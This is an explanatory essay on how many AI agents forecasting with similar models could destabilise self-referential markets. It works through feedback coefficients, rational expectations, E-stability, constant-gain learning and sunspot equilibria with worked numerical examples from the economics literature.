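# Instability when many AI agents forecast with similar models

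## Forecasts that change what they forecast

In a self-referential system, outcomes depend on participants' forecasts of those outcomes. Financial markets are the standard example. What a buyer will pay for a share today depends partly on the price they hope to sell it for later, so forecasts of the price help to set it. Economists have studied such systems for about a century. AI agents now make some of the forecasts, and many of them run on the same few models or close relatives, so they may make similar mistakes at the same time.

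A small market is enough to see the mechanism. An asset pays its owner about 3 a year, indefinitely, while a savings account pays 5 per cent interest. Buyers who expect to resell the asset for 81 next year expect to have 84 by then, payment included, and 84 next year is worth 84/1.05, or 80, today. So if the average forecast of next year's price is 81, today's price is about 80. If the average forecast falls to 39, today's price falls to 40, though nothing about the asset has changed. In general:

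today's price = (average forecast of next year's price + 3) / 1.05

This is a simplified version of the pricing equation that Hommes (2013) applies to the American stock market in *Reflexivity, Expectations Feedback and almost Self-fulfilling Equilibria*.

Weather forecasting has no such loop. *Forecasting with Feedback* (Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, 2023) uses it as an example of forecasting without feedback: people consult the forecast to decide whether to go hiking or evacuate, but their decisions don't directly alter the weather. Weather forecasters can therefore test their methods every day without their forecasts affecting the outcome, while price forecasters cannot. *Forecasts and Reactivity* (2014) found that accuracy had improved for the weather but not for the stock and art markets, despite the growth in data and processing techniques. This fits the idea that feedback makes it harder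 for forecasters to learn, but it doesn't prove it, since markets and the weather differ in many other ways.

A public forecast can equal the outcome it causes. Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed this in 1954, contrary to the economist Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 conclusion that publishing an economic forecast must invalidate it because people act on it and change the outcome. The main requirement, as *Performative Prediction* (2023) explains, is that the outcome changes without jumps as the forecast changes. In the asset market that forecast is 60, because (60 + 3)/1.05 = 60. The proof establishes that such a forecast exists, but gives no reason to think that anyone will find it.

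### Positive and negative feedback

The feedback coefficient α is the amount the outcome changes when the average forecast rises by one unit. In the asset market, α is 1/1.05, or about 0.95. Feedback is positive when α is above zero. In this market, people buy the asset because they expect its price to rise, and their buying raises the price.

In farming, by contrast, a higher price forecast usually lowers the actual price. Farmers who expect a high price for hogs raise more hogs, and the larger supply pushes the price down. The size of α depends on how strongly farmers and buyers respond to prices. Suppose farmers bring 2 more tonnes to market for each one-unit rise in the expected price, and buyers take 4 more tonnes for each one-unit fall in the actual price. Raising the forecast by one unit then lowers the price by half a unit, so α is −0.5.

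Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009), in *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback*, built a matched pair of laboratory markets to isolate the sign. Apart from a small random shock, the two pricing rules were:

- positive feedback: price = 60 + (20/21) × (average forecast − 60)
- negative feedback: price = 60 − (20/21) × (average forecast − 60)

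An average forecast of 81 produces a price of 80 under the first rule (positive feedback) and 40 under the second (negative feedback). Under negative feedback, the forecasters can hardly fail to notice their error of 41. Under positive feedback they miss by only 1, so they look accurate and have little reason to change their minds, even though the price is 20 away from the only level at which forecasts are exactly right. Hommes calls such forecasts "almost self-fulfilling".

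In the asset market, 60 is also the fundamental value, the price justified by the asset's expected payments alone. If the payment is constant, this value is the payment divided by the interest rate, here 3/0.05. If payments grow at a steady rate, it is next year's payment divided by the interest rate minus the growth rate. Economists usually use "bubble" to mean a price well above this value, held up by buyers who expect to resell.

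### Rational expectations

Muth (1961) gave the standard answer to what people in such a market should expect. In *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, he proposed that firms' expectations are, on the whole, the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory. Thomas Sargent, one of the economists who developed the idea, explains in an article for the online economics library Econlib that, in this theory, outcomes do not differ systematically from what people expected. People still make errors, but they do not consistently expect too much or too little.

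Muth argued that if a theory predicted prices much better than firms did, somebody could make money from it by holding stocks of the commodity or selling forecasts, and would keep doing so until the advantage disappeared. He did not assume that farmers solve equations or that they all expect the same thing. A market is in a rational expectations equilibrium when forecasts are correct on average, given that everyone acts on them. In both of the laboratory markets above, that equilibrium is a forecast of 60 and a price of 60, apart from the shocks.

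The rational expectations forecast can be wrong when other people forecast differently, as Evans and McGough (2020) show with a farm market in *Adaptive Learning in Macroeconomics*. In the numbers already used, α is −20/21 and last year's price was 81. There are thousands of farmers, each too small to affect the price. If all but one expect 81 again, this year's price will be 40. The remaining farmer's best forecast is therefore 40, but only because the others are mistaken. The rational expectations forecast of 60 would be wrong by 20. Under the positive rule, the best forecast would be 80, close to the 81 that the others expect, so a clever forecaster would have good reason to go along with their error.

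Rational expectations are thus a property of the whole group, and a forecaster who adopts them alone cannot expect to do well. If nobody starts at the equilibrium, whether people reach it by ordinary learning from past prices depends on α, through a condition called E-stability.

### How AI agents come to forecast or trade

According to *Performative Prediction*, the dominant way of setting up a machine learning problem assumes that the model's predictions do not affect the process generating the data. House prices are a counterexample, because the estimates that the property site Zillow publishes affect what houses sell for, as *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) notes. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a loop in which developers fit a model to data and deploy it, which changes the data that the next model will have to fit.

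Two kinds of AI agent matter most here. One is the language model, a neural network (a very large adjustable formula) that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train further to follow instructions. It forecasts when someone describes a question or a market in words and asks for a number. To make it trade, a programmer adds software that turns its answers into orders.

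A reinforcement learner is a program that learns by trial and error. It takes an action, such as buying, selling or waiting, receives a numerical reward, such as the profit, and shifts towards the actions that have earned the highest rewards in similar conditions. It may never produce an explicit price forecast, but one is implicit in the actions it has learned. Because its trades can move the price, it learns partly from its own effects on the market.

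### Four ways of being alike

Financial regulators have warned about model monoculture, the dependence of many institutions on the same or very similar models. The term covers several situations that may have different consequences.

The simplest case is that every agent uses *the same model*. Agents that ask it the same question get much the same answer, including any of the model's quirks. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied firms that screen applicants for jobs and loans. They showed that the firms' decisions can get worse overall when every firm adopts the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate for any one firm than the alternatives. Their analysis has no feedback through prices, so the result concerns only the loss of variety.

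Agents that share a model can still make different forecasts, because they may work under different instructions and because language models usually choose their words with some randomness. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) tested whether shared components lead different decision-makers to fail the same individuals. The results were mixed for systems built on a common model and depended heavily on how developers had adapted the model to each task.

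*The same training data* had a more reliable effect in those tests, which was to make outcomes more alike. It is also harder to avoid, because a user who switches to another company's model may get the same misconception from the same web pages. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to three models of the 2024 generation, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and asked each for a probability. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means rising and falling together exactly. Part of that correlation comes from defining an error as the forecast minus the outcome, since two forecasters who answered 50 per cent to every question would score 1 even if they had learned nothing in common. Still, all three models tended to overestimate the chance of "yes". Spiro names overlapping training data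 as one possible cause, along with similar fine-tuning and architecture, but does not separate their effects.

Better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often gave the same wrong answer on standard tests. This happened more often among models that shared a developer or an architecture, and also among more accurate models. Developers could in principle train different models that perform equally well, but *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) observes that standard training often fails to produce them unless developers aim for variety.

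Agents with nothing else in common may still read the same live inputs, such as a news feed, a data vendor's figures or a series of recent prices. If a false report enters a shared feed, even quite different models can err together until someone corrects it, whereas a misconception from training lasts until the developer retrains the model. Muth calculates that if only a quarter of firms have the latest news, the average expectation moves as though every firm had the news but gave it a quarter of its proper weight. A feed that reaches everyone at once removes this damping, which helps when the news is true but makes false news more dangerous.

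The last kind of similarity is *the same schedule of updating*, and its effect depends heavily on the sign of the feedback. In the earlier example with α at −20/21, the farmers all expected 81 and therefore got 40. If they all now switch to expecting 40, the next price is about 79, then about 42, and the swings take many years to die down. If only half of them revise their forecasts each year, the average forecast becomes 60.5 and the price is about 59.5, which nearly ends the swings in one step. Under positive feedback, staggering the updates makes the error last longer. If all the forecasters revise from 81 to 80, the next price is about 79.0; if half keep the old forecast, it is about 79.5.

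More complex models do not establish whether simultaneous or staggered updating is safer. In *Characterizing Oscillations in Heterogeneous Populations of Coordinators and Anticoordinators* (2022), some agents prefer the popular option and others the unpopular one. When they update simultaneously, either all agents of a type switch or none do. The equilibria are the same as when agents update one at a time, but the paths can differ. Staggered updating can also create differences between agents. The traders in *Evolution of heterogeneity in an agent-based market model* start out identical and become different because each one revises its view of market volatility at random times. Yet *Boom and bust in continuous time evolving economic model* (2008) describes a simple economy that is steady when everyone updates together and oscillates when they do not.

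### The question in two parts

Whether similar AI forecasters make a market unstable depends on whether the market returns to equilibrium after a small error and whether errors cancel or add up across agents.

If everyone in the positive-feedback market expects the last price to repeat, and a stray error puts the price at 80, the price returns to 60 but takes about 14 rounds to cover half the distance. If the forecasters extrapolate recent rises instead, the price may climb first and may never return to 60.

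Muth wrote that differences between firms' expectations have a negligible effect on the total, as long as one firm's deviation from the rational forecast is not strongly correlated with the others'. If 100 forecasters are each off by about 10, independently and with no common bias, their average is off by about 1. If they all make the same error, the average is off by 10. According to Hommes (2013) in *Market Psychology, Animal Spirits and Reflexivity*, the central issue for markets with human forecasters is whether their expectations are correlated and, if so, on what.

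The two questions are linked because feedback can magnify forecast errors that don't cancel out. Suppose every forecaster persistently expects 1 more than the price turns out to be. Under the positive rule, the market can settle only at 80, because 81 is the only forecast that produces a price 1 lower. The shared error of 1 has therefore moved the price by 20. Under the negative rule, the same error moves it by about 0.5. In general, the shift is the shared error multiplied by α/(1 − α), which grows very large as α approaches 1. This does not make similarity harmful in itself. A thousand copies of one model that all forecast 60 will hold either market at 60, but a varied crowd with a common bias will not.

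## The E-stability test for agents who share a model

In the 1980s, economists worked out when forecasters who learn from past prices will converge to a rational expectations equilibrium. They were modeling people, and they usually gave everyone the same forecasting model to keep the algebra short. That simplification suits a market of identical AI agents, provided the agents learn roughly as the theory assumes.

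The market is linear:

price = μ + α × (average forecast) + noise

Here μ is a constant, α is the feedback coefficient and the noise averages zero. Both laboratory markets of Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues have this form. In the positive-feedback market, α is 20/21 and μ is about 2.9. In the negative-feedback market, α is −20/21 and μ is about 117. The equilibrium forecast, μ/(1 − α), is 60 in both.

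### From belief to outcome

Start with agents who think that the price varies at random around some fixed level, a. This is their perceived law of motion, the model that they believe describes the market:

price = a + noise

Agents who believe this forecast a in every round. Putting that forecast into the market equation gives the actual law of motion, which is how the price behaves when everyone acts on the belief:

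price = μ + αa + noise

The agents are right that the price varies around a fixed level, but they may be wrong about what that level is. Economists write the rule that turns the believed level, a, into the actual level as T(a) = μ + αa. The two levels are equal only at the equilibrium, which is 60 in both laboratory markets, so T(60) = 60.

In the positive-feedback market, agents who believe in 81 keep seeing prices around 80. Each time they revise towards what they see, the price moves a little further and they have to revise again. The E-stability equation describes this chase as a smooth movement:

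da/dτ = T(a) − a

The left-hand side is how fast the belief changes, and the right-hand side is the gap between what the belief produces and the belief. Time, τ, is notional and does not run at the same pace as rounds of the market. An equilibrium is E-stable if beliefs slightly away from it return to it under this equation. In this market, the distance to equilibrium shrinks at the rate 1 − α when α is below 1 and grows when α is above 1, so the test is whether α is below 1.

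QuantEcon's *Least Squares Learning in Self-Referential Models*, an online lecture with code, simulates both cases with μ = 1. At α = 0.6, the agents' beliefs gather around the equilibrium of 2.5. At α = 1.4, an equilibrium still exists at −2.5, but beliefs move away from it. An average forecast that is 1 above the equilibrium makes the price 1.4 above it, so the agents conclude that their forecasts were too low.

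The E-stability test sets no lower limit on α. Even α = −50 passes, because a stronger price move against a mistaken belief corrects the belief faster, and a belief that changes continuously cannot overshoot. Real agents update their beliefs in steps, so strongly negative feedback can make them overshoot.

Most forecasting models have more than one parameter. Suppose the price also depends on something everyone can observe, such as the weather w, which adds a term δw to the market equation. Agents now estimate a level a and a coefficient b on the weather. Evans and McGough show that the map becomes T(a, b) = (μ + αa, δ + αb). The correct coefficient is δ/(1 − α), because the weather affects the price both directly and through everyone's forecasts. The condition for learning it is again that α is below 1.

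In general, if φ stands for all the numbers in the model, the equation is

dφ/dτ = T(φ) − φ

and the equilibrium is E-stable if every eigenvalue of T's derivative there has a real part below 1. The derivative is a table showing how far each number in the actual law moves when agents change each number in the perceived law. An eigenvalue is, roughly, the feedback coefficient for one particular combination of errors. Imagine a model that forecasts two assets, where each price rises by 0.5 if its own forecast rises by 1 and by 0.6 if the other asset's forecast does. Either asset looks safe alone. But if the shared model is 1 too high on both, both prices come out 1.1 too high. The eigenvalues are 1.1 and −0.1, and the market fails the test because of errors that the two forecasts have in common.

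Agents can also correct some beliefs faster than others within one market. In the asset market with 5 per cent interest, the feedback on the believed price level is about 0.95. Suppose the payments vary, and 90 per cent of any change in them carries over to the next year. The feedback on agents' belief about how the price responds to payments is then 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86, because some of the change will have faded by the time they resell. Under the E-stability equation, a shared mistake about that response disappears about three times as fast as one about the level.

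Economists use the many-variable test mainly to study central banks. They have found that an economy can have exactly one well-behaved rational expectations equilibrium that people cannot learn. For example, Evans and McGough report that a central bank can cause expectations to diverge by holding its interest rate fixed.

### Why the equation describes real learners

Nobody revises beliefs smoothly in notional time. The learners in the original theory use least squares: they run a regression on past data and run it again as each new observation arrives. If they are estimating only a price level, the regression amounts to taking the average of all past prices. As Moll (2024), in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, sets out, they can do this without storing the old prices:

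new forecast = old forecast + (1/t) × (latest price − old forecast)

where t is the number of prices seen so far. Bray and Savin proved in 1986 that learners of this kind converge to the equilibrium with probability one if α is below 1. Marcet and Sargent reached the same result in 1989 by a more general route, which also showed that if α is above 1 the probability of convergence is zero. The dividing line is exactly the one that the E-stability equation gives.

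Stochastic approximation, a branch of mathematics, links the two. Each round moves the forecast by a fraction 1/t of the latest error. Part of that error is noise, which is as likely to push the forecast up as down. The rest is T(a) − a, which pushes in the same direction as long as the forecast stays roughly constant. When t is large, the forecast changes little over, say, a hundred rounds, so the noise largely cancels out while the systematic pushes add up, and the forecast drifts along the path of the equation.

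For this to work, the steps must shrink at a suitable rate. Moll gives the usual conditions. The steps must add up to infinity, so that learners can recover from any starting point, but the sum of their squares must be finite, so that noise eventually stops moving the learners. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy both conditions.

Shrinking steps also make learning slow. QuantEcon notes that notional time grows only as the logarithm of the number of observations. To halve their distance from equilibrium, least-squares learners must therefore multiply their data by 2 raised to the power 1/(1 − α). They need four times as much data at α = 0.5 and about a million times as much at α = 0.95. In the second case, agents that had seen 100 prices would have to see roughly 100 million to get halfway to equilibrium.

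Both laboratory markets pass the E-stability test, but they converge at very different speeds. Suppose each opens with one past price of 81, there is no noise, and everyone forecasts the average of past prices. With negative feedback, a single new price brings the average to within 1 of the equilibrium. With positive feedback, the average is still near 78 after fifty prices.

Divergence can be just as slow. At α = 1.1, the same learners' distance from equilibrium doubles only when their data grow about a thousandfold, so an observer could easily mistake such a market for one with α = 0.95.

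### How fast the agents update

Averaging all past prices is a poor way to follow a market that changes. A common alternative is to give the latest error a fixed weight, the gain γ:

new forecast = old forecast + γ × (latest price − old forecast)

Prices then count for less as they age. With γ = 1, agents ignore every price except the last and use it as their forecast. Evans and McGough give 0.01 to 0.05 as typical gains in models of quarterly economic data. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent of the gain is how far new prices shift its forecast, whether because a developer retrains the model on them or because the agent reads them before it answers.

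The arithmetic is short. If the forecast is d above the equilibrium, then the price is αd above it, apart from noise. The forecast error is therefore αd − d, and after the update the forecast is d + γ(αd − d) above the equilibrium. Each round thus multiplies the deviation by 1 − γ(1 − α):

| | γ = 0.05 | γ = 0.4 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = −1.5 | 0.875 | 0 | −1.5 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.975 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
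| α = 0.95 | 0.9975 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| α = 1.1 | 1.005 | 1.04 | 1.1 |

The deviation shrinks toward zero if the multiplier lies between −1 and 1. With a gain of 0.05, it halves in about 27 rounds at α = 0.5 and in about 277 rounds at α = 0.95. At α = 1.1 it grows, doubling about every 139 rounds.

The top row is the one that the E-stability test does not prepare us for. At α = −1.5 the test is passed with room to spare, yet agents who repeat the last price wreck the market. Say the equilibrium is 60 and they start with a forecast of 61. The price comes out at 58.5, then 62.25, then about 56.6, and after ten rounds it is near 118. The agents are correcting a real error each time, but all of them correct it fully and at once, so together they overshoot. With a gain of 0.4 the same agents would land on 60 after one revision. Any gain below 0.8 is stable, and the general threshold is

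γ < 2/(1 − α)

For a gain of 0.05, this matters only if α is below −39, so economists with quarterly data rarely encounter it. Agents that react strongly to each new price could encounter it at much less negative values of α.

Whether an identical model is dangerous therefore depends on where it is used. If all agents forecast that the last price will repeat, their errors fade quickly at α = 0.5, fade slowly at 0.95, and grow at −1.5 or 1.1. Slower updating can stabilize the market at −1.5, but at 1.1 it only delays the instability.

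Slow updating has a cost when feedback is positive, since old errors last longer, but fast updating has one too. A constant gain never shrinks, so agents keep reacting to noise, and their reactions feed into the price. When they estimate only a price level, the variance of the price, compared with its variance in equilibrium, is

1 + α²γ / [(1 − α)(2 − γ(1 − α))]

At a gain of 0.05, learning adds about 1 per cent to the price variance when α is 0.5 and about 45 per cent when α is 0.95. At α = 0.95, agents who repeat the last price correct their errors about twenty times as fast as agents with a gain of 0.05, but they raise the price variance to about ten times its equilibrium level. The variance grows without limit as α approaches either edge of the stable range. Even when the model passes the test, an unlucky run of shocks can carry constant-gain learners far from equilibrium for long periods,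 which economists call escape dynamics.

A change in the market can mislead everyone who shares a model in the same way. Evans and McGough simulate a farm market in which the government suddenly imposes a 50 per cent sales tax. Farmers produce less and the price jumps. Their shared model does not include the tax, so at first they attribute much of the jump to the observable cost factor in the model. They then cut production further and the price overshoots. They soon correct the mistake as new data arrive.

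### When the shared model leaves something out

The agents in the tax example could eventually learn the truth, but agents often can't, because no parameter values would make their model correct. Moll argues that we should expect this to be normal in economics. To forecast an interest rate with full rationality, a household would have to forecast the whole distribution of wealth and income across the economy, which even specialists' computers can't do. People use simpler models of prices instead, so learning can at best give them the best version of a simple model.

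Suppose two public indicators, A and B, each add their value directly to the price. Both average zero, and when A is one unit higher, B is typically half a unit higher. The agents' shared model includes A but not B:

perceived: price = a + bA + noise

actual: price = μ + αa + (1 + αb)A + B + noise

The actual law contains a term that the agents' model has no room for. When they regress the price on A, the regression gives A the credit for its own effect and for the half unit of B that tends to come with it. The map for their coefficient is therefore T(b) = 1.5 + αb, and they settle at b = 1.5/(1 − α). With direct effects δ₁ and δ₂ in place of 1, the general formula is

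b = (δ₁ + δ₂ × cov(A, B)/var(A)) / (1 − α)

where the fraction with the covariance measures how much B typically moves with A. This resting point is a restricted perceptions equilibrium: agents make the best forecasts that their model allows, given that everyone else uses it too. Evans and McGough show that it is stable under the same condition as before, α below 1.

It can also be badly wrong. The table gives the change in the price when one indicator rises by one unit and the other stays put:

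| | A, if agents use both | B, if agents use both | A, if agents omit B | B, if agents omit B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| α = 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 1 |
| α = 0.95 | 20 | 20 | 29.5 | 1 |

Since nobody forecasts from B, expectations neither amplify nor dampen its effect, which stays at 1 in every market. With strong positive feedback, the price responds far less to B, and more to A, than it would in the rational expectations equilibrium. With negative feedback, it responds more to B and less to A.

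The forecast errors give the agents little warning. Apart from noise, the error is B − A/2 for every α, so it is no larger at α = 0.95, where the price is far from its rational expectations value, than at α = 0.5, where the price is fairly close to that value. The error is also uncorrelated with A, the only indicator the agents use, so agents who check their errors against A will find nothing to fix.

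*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) treats this as the ordinary situation for AI systems that learn a model of their surroundings, since a neural network's model may be unable to represent the truth. Such an agent "converges calmly to a wrong model", and the data never contradict it because the agent's own behaviour determines what it observes. That is a little too strong for the market above, where the data do contradict the model and comparing the errors with B would show it. In a single-model market, where every agent runs on the same model, nobody makes that comparison.

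Giving agents a correct alternative doesn't always help. Evans and McGough describe a study in which agents weigh two models of a market as evidence comes in. One model can represent the rational expectations equilibrium, while the other wrongly assumes that one of the market's coefficients drifts over time. When feedback is positive, the agents can end up choosing the wrong model, because positive feedback partly confirms whatever they believe.

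### What the test leaves out

E-stability is a local property, meaning it only concerns beliefs that start near a given equilibrium, and a market may have several. Suppose agents in the earlier asset market believe that any gap between the price and its fundamental value multiplies by c each year. Forecasting next year's gap from last year's, they expect it to be c² times as large, so the actual multiplier is c²/1.05. One equilibrium is c = 0, where no gap lasts, and it is E-stable. The other is c = 1.05, a bubble that grows by 5 per cent a year, and it is not E-stable. Agents who start at 1.04 drift back towards 0, but agents who start at 1.06 drift upwards and never return, even though c = 0 is E-stable.

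When there are several equilibria, proofs that the agents' estimates are certain to converge usually need a projection facility, which moves the estimates back into a permitted region if an update would take them outside it. Real forecasters don't have this safeguard unless someone adds it.

Stability also depends on how the agents' forecasting model is written. The same equilibrium can be stable under one form of the model and unstable under another, and the conditions for stability can be stricter when the model includes superfluous terms. This matters for sunspots, which are signals unrelated to fundamentals that agents might still include in their model.

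Stability also depends on how the agents learn. Least-squares learners act as if the market followed a fixed law, although their own learning keeps changing it. QuantEcon quotes Marcet and Sargent's admission that their agents act on a "continually falsified assumption". Trend followers, who expect the latest price movement to continue, may behave quite differently. Suppose they forecast the last price plus some multiple g of the last change. The positive-feedback laboratory market passes the test because its α is 20/21, but if g is above 1.05, the price swings ever more widely around 60.

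*Least Squares Learning?* (Bao, Dai and Duffy, 2023) reports an experiment in which laboratory participants were told the correct form of the forecasting model and adjusted its numbers over 50 periods. The equilibrium was E-stable, and 93.1 per cent of participants reached it, although only 20.3 per cent could be classified as least-squares learners. So the test can predict where people's forecasts settle even when it misdescribes how they learn. However, these participants were given the right form of model, and finding that form is a large part of the forecasting problem.

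### Reasoning to the equilibrium

Agents who know how the market works might be able to reason their way to the equilibrium before trading starts, without using past prices. Guesnerie (1992), in *An Exploration of the Eductive Justifications of the Rational-Expectations Hypothesis*, worked out when this is possible.

In a farm market with μ = 60 and α = −0.5, the equilibrium price is 40. Forecasts can't be negative, so the price can't exceed 60. Every farmer can see this and knows that the others can too, so nobody will forecast more than 60. The price therefore can't fall below 60 − 0.5 × 60, or 30. Nobody will then forecast less than 30, so the price can't exceed 45, which means it can't fall below 37.5. Repeating this reasoning narrows the range toward 40. If α is −2, the farmers can't narrow the range beyond 0 to 60, because forecasts of up to 60 could push the price down to zero, which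 everyone already knew was the minimum.

An equilibrium that agents can reach in this way is eductively stable. This requires α to lie between −1 and 1, which is stricter than E-stability because it rules out strongly negative feedback. In farming terms, supply must respond less to the expected price than demand responds to the actual one. Guesnerie points out that the steps of this reasoning follow the same path as prices in a market where everyone expects the last price to repeat, which is why −1 is also the lower limit for agents with a gain of 1.

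Even when a market passes this test, agents can need many steps of reasoning to get close to the equilibrium. In the half-strength farm market, a handful of steps brings the range of possible prices to within 1 of the equilibrium. With positive feedback of 20/21, agents who begin by knowing only that the price lies between 0 and 120 would need about 84 steps, each relying on everyone else having completed the one before. In more realistic economies, even that many steps may not be enough. Evans, Guesnerie and McGough (2014), in *Eductive Stability in Real Business Cycle Models*, found that the equilibrium of a standard model of booms and slumps is never eductively stable, because people's plans are too sensitive to what they expect.

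Guesnerie's farmers decide alone and can't be sure what the others are thinking. Copies of one AI model that knew they were copies might predict each other more easily, since each could treat its own conclusion as evidence of what the rest will conclude. Neither test covers whether they would use that knowledge.

*Adaptive versus eductive learning* (Bao and Duffy, 2016) compared the two tests in the laboratory. Participants knew the price equation, which made reasoning possible, and traded in markets with α at −0.5, −0.9, −2 or −4. All four values are E-stable, but only the first two are eductively stable. At −0.5 and −0.9, prices converged reliably, sometimes in the first period. At −2 and −4, some markets converged within 50 periods, but more did not.

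This fits Guesnerie's idea that strongly negative feedback makes coordination fragile, but it doesn't show that failed reasoning was the cause. Participants who were simply learning from past prices would have produced the same failures if they revised their forecasts too much. By the gain threshold, they would have had to move their forecasts less than two-thirds of the way towards the latest price at α = −2, and less than two-fifths at α = −4, for prices to converge.

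## How learners can come to believe in an irrelevant signal

Forecasters can also respond to things that have no bearing on an asset's value. In the nineteenth century, the economist William Stanley Jevons tried to explain booms and slumps by the cycle of sunspots, the dark spots on the sun. Shell (2007) explains in *Sunspot Equilibrium* that economists later used "sunspot" as a spoof, to mean a random signal that affects neither people's tastes nor their resources. Such a signal can still move prices if everyone expects it to. Their forecasts then come true, so checking them against the data gives nobody a reason to drop the signal.

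Cass and Shell (1983), in *Do Sunspots Matter?*, asked when an irrelevant signal, which they called sunspots, can affect an economy of fully rational people. In their small economy, the same goods are available whether or not sunspots appear. If everyone can trade in advance and agrees on the odds, sunspots change nothing, because people who dislike risk insure one another against them. Sunspots can matter if some people enter the economy too late to buy this insurance, and they must matter if people disagree about the odds, since people then bet on the sunspots and the bets change who gets what. Maskin and Tirole (1987), in *Correlated Equilibria and Sunspots*, found another economy in which an irrelevant signal matters only if agents observe it differently. So in some economies, similarity among agents prevents sunspots from having any effect.

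These results concern which equilibria exist. E-stability helps to answer the separate question of how people might come to believe in a sunspot.

### A signal that confirms itself

Let y be the gap between the price and its fundamental value. In a market where today's price depends on the forecast of the next one,

y(t) = α × expected y(t + 1)

In the asset market with 5 per cent interest, α is 1/1.05. A gap of zero is always an equilibrium.

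Now suppose α is −2 and everyone can see a light that is either red or green and has a 75% chance of changing colour each period. They all believe the price is 4 above the fundamental value when the light is red and 4 below when it is green. When it is red, they expect next period's gap to be 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × (−4), or −2. Multiplying by α gives a gap of 4 today, which is what they believed. The light is unrelated to the asset, but anyone who ignored it would forecast worse.

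The same thing can happen with a signal s that takes any value. Let λ be its persistence, meaning that its expected value next period is λ times its value now. The agents' perceived law of motion is

y = a + bs

They therefore expect a gap of a + bλs next period, and the actual law of motion is

y = αa + αλbs

so T(a) = αa and T(b) = αλb. If λ is exactly 1/α, then T(b) = b and a signal of any weight confirms itself. At α = −2, λ is −0.5. When the signal stands at 4, agents with b = 1 forecast −2 and get 4, while agents with b = 3 forecast −6 and get 12. Evans and McGough (2007), in *Representations and Sunspot Stability*, work through this case and find that agents can learn the sunspot if α is below −1.

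The constant, a, behaves like the believed price level in the previous section, so it returns to zero only if α is below 1. The signal must also not explode, which rules out values from −1 to 1, so α must be below −1. At α = 2 a sunspot equilibrium exists, but agents who start slightly off it will not stay near it.

| α | Persistence the signal needs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.5 | Agents can learn the sunspot |
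| −0.5 | −2 | The signal would explode, changing sign each period |
| 1/1.05 | 1.05 | The signal would explode, growing 5 per cent a year |
| 2 | 0.5 | The sunspot exists but agents cannot learn it |

The third row is ordinary asset pricing, where the signal grows by 5 per cent a year. Such a signal is the bubble from the previous section. Stationary sunspots keep returning to their average, so they cannot occur in the asset market.

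Values of α like −2 arise in models of money. *Statistical sunspots* (Branch, McGough and Zhu, 2022) describes an economy in which people work when young, save their earnings as cash and spend it when old. If they expect money to buy more in future, they need less of it, so they work less now and its value today falls. In this economy α is 1 minus a standard measure of risk aversion, so a risk aversion of 3 gives an α of −2.

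### Starting without the belief

The belief can begin by chance. If agents give the signal no weight, prices don't respond to it, so agents see no reason to start using it. But if prices contain some noise, a chance correlation between the noise and the signal will move b away from zero. In the linear market nothing pushes b back, because the new value is as self-confirming as zero was.

Woodford (1990), in *Learning to Believe in Sunspots*, proved a stronger result for a money economy like the one above, without reducing it to a linear equation. The agents revise their beliefs by stochastic approximation, the method behind least-squares learning. Woodford showed that the economy may converge to a sunspot equilibrium even if the agents do not initially believe that outcomes differ much between sunspot states, and gave conditions under which it does so with probability one. The agents do have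 to keep track of the signal in case it is useful.

A later paper, *Stable near-rational sunspot equilibria* (Evans and McGough, 2019), suggests why a tiny weight can grow. Its agents use linear forecasts in a nonlinear market. If α is again −2 and the signal's persistence is −0.55, T(b) is 1.1b near equilibrium, so a weight of 0.01 produces an actual weight of 0.011, and the agents revise upwards. In a linear market the weight would grow without limit. But if large expected movements have proportionally smaller effects on the price, the growth stops at a definite weight. With a persistence of −0.45, T(b) is 0.9b and the weight shrinks to zero.

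This also answers an old objection to sunspots, that no real signal would have a persistence of exactly 1/α. Evans and McGough show that the exact requirement comes from treating the market as linear. If the market is somewhat nonlinear, a range of values near 1/α works.

### The same signal in another form

Agents can believe in the same sunspot and write it into their forecasting model in different ways. Instead of using the signal's level, they might forecast from the last price gap and the latest news about the signal:

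y(t) = c × y(t − 1) + d × news

With α = −2 and c = −0.5, this describes the same prices as before. But the actual coefficient on the last gap is now T(c) = αc², which changes what the agents can learn. If they believe that c is −0.51, the actual coefficient is about −0.52, twice as far from −0.5. If they believe it is −0.49, their estimate drifts towards zero and the signal loses its lasting effect on prices.

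Evans and Honkapohja (2001), in *Expectational Stability of Resonant Frequency Sunspot Equilibria*, concluded that agents could learn only sunspots with a finite number of states, like the red and green light. The 2007 paper by Evans and McGough showed that learning depends instead on whether agents forecast from the persistent signal itself, a form known as the common-factor representation. If they do, they can learn any sunspot equilibrium of this market when α is below −1. If they forecast from the last gap and the news, they cannot learn any of these equilibria, including the one based on the red and green light.

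Economists had often treated sunspots as a curiosity because agents in their models could not learn them. That conclusion now looks less secure, since it depended partly on which regression the economist had given the agents. For the same reason, knowing α and the signal is not enough to predict what a group of learners will do.

### Sunspots in ordinary asset markets

Branch and colleagues found a different kind of sunspot, which can arise even when α is between 0 and 1 and the market has only one rational expectations equilibrium. It requires agents whose model leaves something out. The market equation is

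y(t) = α × expected y(t + 1) + z(t)

where z is a persistent shock that the agents don't observe. They all forecast from the last price and an irrelevant signal. (Prices are again measured from their average.) Because they cannot see what makes prices persistent, they attribute some of the persistence to the signal, and acting on that belief makes it partly true. The paper calls the result a statistical sunspot.

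Suppose α is 0.9, the hidden shock and the signal both have a persistence of 0.5, and their random changes are equally large. With rational expectations, the price would also have a persistence of 0.5. By the paper's formulas, agents who forecast only from the last price estimate its persistence at about 0.90, because their forecasts feed back into the price and make it more persistent.

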